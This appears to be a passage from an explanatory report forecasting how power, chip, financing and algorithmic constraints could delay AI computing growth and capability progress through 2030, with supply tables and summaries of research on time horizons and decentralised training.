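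The delay also starts late:

| End of year | Power the trend needs | Power on the middle path | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 GW | 64 GW | 0 |
| 2027 | 96 GW | 98 GW | 0 |
| 2028 | 171 GW | 132 GW | 0.3 |
| 2029 | 305 GW | 166 GW | 0.7 |
| 2030 | 545 GW | 200 GW | 1.1 |

On this path, AI has enough power until the end of 2027, so the short delays at today's largest sites do not rule out a much larger shortage in 2029. On the low path, power would already be short in 2026.

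### Which assumptions matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the supply at 200 GW in 2030.

| Assumption | Power the trend needs in 2030 | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 545 GW | 1.1 |
| Computing grows 2.0-fold a year | 179 GW | 0 |
| Computing grows 3.3-fold a year | 2,180 GW | 2.0 |
| Efficiency improves 1.29-fold a year | 820 GW | 1.5 |
| Efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year | 386 GW | 0.7 |
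| AI was using only 18 GW at the end of 2025 | 327 GW | 0.5 |

The growth rate of computing makes the most difference. If it falls below 2.05-fold a year for reasons other than a power shortage, 200 GW is enough. At the 3.3-fold rate that Epoch AI measured from 2022, computing would need more than 2,000 GW, which nobody could build in five years. This is a reason to doubt that the faster trend could last, regardless of transformer supply.

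A large error in the supply estimate has a fairly small effect on an AI forecast. Computing on the trend doubles every nine months, so doubling the supply of power shortens the delay by nine months. Estimating 200 GW when the true figure is 400 GW would be a huge error for a turbine maker, but it would change the forecast date by less than a year.

### Chips and memory

Chips, rather than power, could be the binding constraint. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not the processors themselves, held back chip production in 2025.

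Dean's estimates of chip area and performance imply that computing can grow about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, computing in 2030 would be 58 times that of 2025, and the chips would need about 320 GW. Europe 2031 projects 370 GW, which implies 66 times the computing of 2025. Both multiples are well above the 36 times that the middle power path allows and close to the 63 times of the high path. Chips are therefore a tighter limit than power only if AI can get more than about 320 GW by 2030.

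Chipmakers are also investing more than equipment makers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 alone, more than 20 times the total that companies have committed to the new North American transformer factories. Chip output can rise quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because each chip was more powerful. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but no maker of large turbines or transformers has reported a comparable increase.

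A shortage of computing doesn't show which input is scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the world's capacity to run AI models with the demand for their output, counted in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. A model first processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it writes.

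Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second if requests were short, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of some coding agents. Rough estimates put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI expected prices to rise. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% in the first months of 2026. Higher prices let AI companies bid more for power and chips.

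Faster memory and better software also let companies serve more customers without more electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A shortage of power would therefore restrict AI use less than the table of supply paths suggests.

### Money

An AI data centre costs very roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, the 24 GW that AI may add in 2026 would cost about $1 trillion, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of this year's spending. Continuing the trend would require adding 240 GW in 2030 alone, which would cost $9.6 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's current annual economic output.

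The middle path is much cheaper. Its 170 GW of additions would cost $6.8 trillion over five years. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, AI companies could afford only 125 GW, so money would be the tighter limit. Power would become the tighter limit if spending grew by more than about 15% a year. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, so if that continues, power would limit growth before money does.

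Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for one expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly that much in debt:

- They agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.
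- They lent $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Google will cover part of the losses if the company renting the buildings stops paying.

Lenders charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee and 5.75% on most of the rest, so they were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself for a higher interest rate. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It also observed that Anthropic used several developers because sites with a grid connection, permits and equipment were scarce, which suggests that finding powered buildings was harder than raising money.

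However, the guarantees depend on the financial health of a few suppliers, which profit from the boom. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To keep expanding after that, they would have to borrow, use savings or sell shares. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, called capital the primary bottleneck. These companies are younger than Google or Microsoft and pay more to borrow, so they probably run short of money sooner.

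A loss of financing could end the AI computing boom faster than any equipment shortage. Transformer factories that fall behind still deliver transformers, but lenders can stop lending within weeks, as they did to American power developers after Enron collapsed. Spending and equipment orders would then fall, which would end the shortage.

### What a shortage means for the leading labs

The largest AI developers could keep increasing their computing power for years after growth in the world total slows, by taking a bigger share of that total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most chips used less than half.

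On the middle path, OpenAI and Anthropic could grow their computing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030 if their combined share of the world's AI computing rose from 20% to 54%. Other users of AI chips would absorb the whole shortage. Both companies have been growing faster than that, and OpenAI's computing has roughly quadrupled each year. If both quadrupled theirs every year, they would need every AI chip in the world before the end of 2028, and after that they could grow only as fast as the world total.

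A developer that can outbid others and would accept 2.5-fold growth would therefore be delayed by at most about 1.1 years, the worldwide delay. A developer whose own forecasts require fourfold growth would fall behind them sooner.

### If progress depends on computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the most direct estimate of how slower growth in computing would delay AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure AI ability by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing OpenAI used for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

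Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too, and each improvement can make the next one harder to find. When computing grows steadily, these assumptions lead to a simple rule:

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research computing

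Growth here means the exponential growth rate, so halving the rate for computing halves it for time horizons. To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since versions of the same model share their algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model requires, but levelled off slightly for the largest versions. The researchers do not consider this test decisive, because it covers only two families of models.

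Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. A system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slowdown. The delays would be longer if returns to computing are also diminishing, as the levelling off may indicate.

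If time horizons follow computing, the 1.1-year delay in computing on the middle power path would also delay AI ability by 1.1 years, provided that research keeps the same share of the chips. Whitfill and colleagues found a much longer delay, mainly because they looked further ahead and at a sharper slowdown.

### If progress depends on algorithms

A power shortage matters less if algorithms improve without extra computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, then separated the gains due to training compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI summarises the result as a sixfold yearly fall in the training compute needed for the same ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold, based on the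 models that reach a given level with the least training compute. That range probably overstates progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can copy methods and learn from the output of stronger models.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year regardless of how fast computing grows, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (2.5 × 6). Making up the 2.7-fold shortfall then takes only about four months.

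Recent evidence favours a large role for algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI models' abilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, imply that a site like OpenAI's in Abilene could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days if its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast considered a training run 2,000 times that size for 2030.

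Progress has also sped up at times when computing did not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, while growth in new computing capacity was slowing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs might explain part of this, but the world's supply of chips did not grow seven times faster.

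### Why algorithms need computing too

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use far more computing than the final training run. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore depend on experiments that used many times as much computing. Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

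Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both inputs:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research computing.

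Research computing in 2030 is 2.7 times smaller on the middle path than on the trend. With the same labour, software would improve about 36% more slowly (1 − 2.7^−0.45). If software would otherwise have improved sixfold a year, the shortages of 2028 to 2030 leave AI about 0.7 years behind the trend by the end of the decade.

| What drives better algorithms | AI's delay at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
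| Computing alone, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 1.1 years |
| Labour and computing, using Tadepalli's formula | 0.7 years |
| Neither; a sixfold gain every year | 0.4 years |
| Neither; a 60-fold gain every year | 0.2 years |

The delay would be shorter if AI systems replaced much of the human labour, although they would also need chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, predicted that automation would speed up research substantially once AI could handle tasks that take people tens of hours.

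In the extreme case, AI systems improve the algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and colleagues assume it does not happen. It can happen only if the returns to research do not diminish too fast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the objection that some methods help only in larger training runs. In an invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Without more computing power, researchers would never see most of that benefit. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. The companies have not published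 the data that would settle this.

An intelligence explosion would also change which years matter, because a power shortage can delay it only by starting first. A shortage that starts in 2028 could not delay an explosion in 2027, but it could postpone one that would otherwise come in 2030 by reducing research computing in the two years before. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose restricting research computing deliberately, by capping the share of computing used to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its research computing by a factor of more than four. The middle power path causes a smaller and later cut.

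These estimates will be hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Spreading training over many sites

Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by 2030 if past trends continued. Few places could supply that much power to one site, so companies may turn to decentralised training, which splits a run across several data centres.

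In the simplest way to train one model across several sites, each site holds a full copy and trains it on different data. The sites then share their changes to the model, average them and continue. The connection between sites can be a bottleneck. If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers at two bytes each, one exchange moves about 16 trillion bits, which takes about 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging after every step would more than double the training time.

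Sites can instead exchange less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each copy trains for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps, the 16-second exchange comes about every 80 minutes and adds 0.3% to the training time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can waste some of the training.

Decentralised training makes more of the potential electricity supply usable, but it doesn't generate any electricity, so the 200 GW calculation stays the same. Idle capacity on the American grid is spread over 22 areas, so a company that can train in ten places can use amounts of spare power too small for a single giant site. Companies can already run experiments and serve customers from separate sites. If most frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, few companies will have to divide a training run before 2030.

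### Limits that matter only after 2030

The trend cannot last far into the 2030s, because by 2033 it would need about 3,100 GW, nearly as much as the world generates today. Either growth in computing will have to slow or efficiency will have to improve much faster than 1.4-fold a year, whether or not electrical transformers are scarce in 2028.

AI could still keep improving. Epoch AI expects no "wall" if growth in the leading labs' computing slows around 2029. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each generation would do more work per watt. On the middle path, if AI still added 34 GW a year, its power would reach 370 GW in 2035 and its computing would be about ten times the 2030 level.

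Metal shortages are also more likely after 2030, partly because equipment shortages come first. Adding 34 GW a year takes 0.9 to 1.7 million tonnes of copper, or 3 to 6% of annual world use. The trend's 240 GW in 2030 would take 6.5 to 12 million tonnes. If transformer and turbine makers expand enough to end the equipment shortage, a copper shortage will become likely sooner.

Companies will soon decide how much equipment is available in the early 2030s. GE Vernova is selling turbine slots for 2031, a transformer factory takes about three years to open, and a copper mine that already has permits takes about five. But buyers may hesitate to order for 2032 because improving algorithms and chips make it hard to predict how much power they will need. If they wait until they are sure, the delay after 2030 could be longer than the one before it, even with more money available and enough metal in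 the ground.
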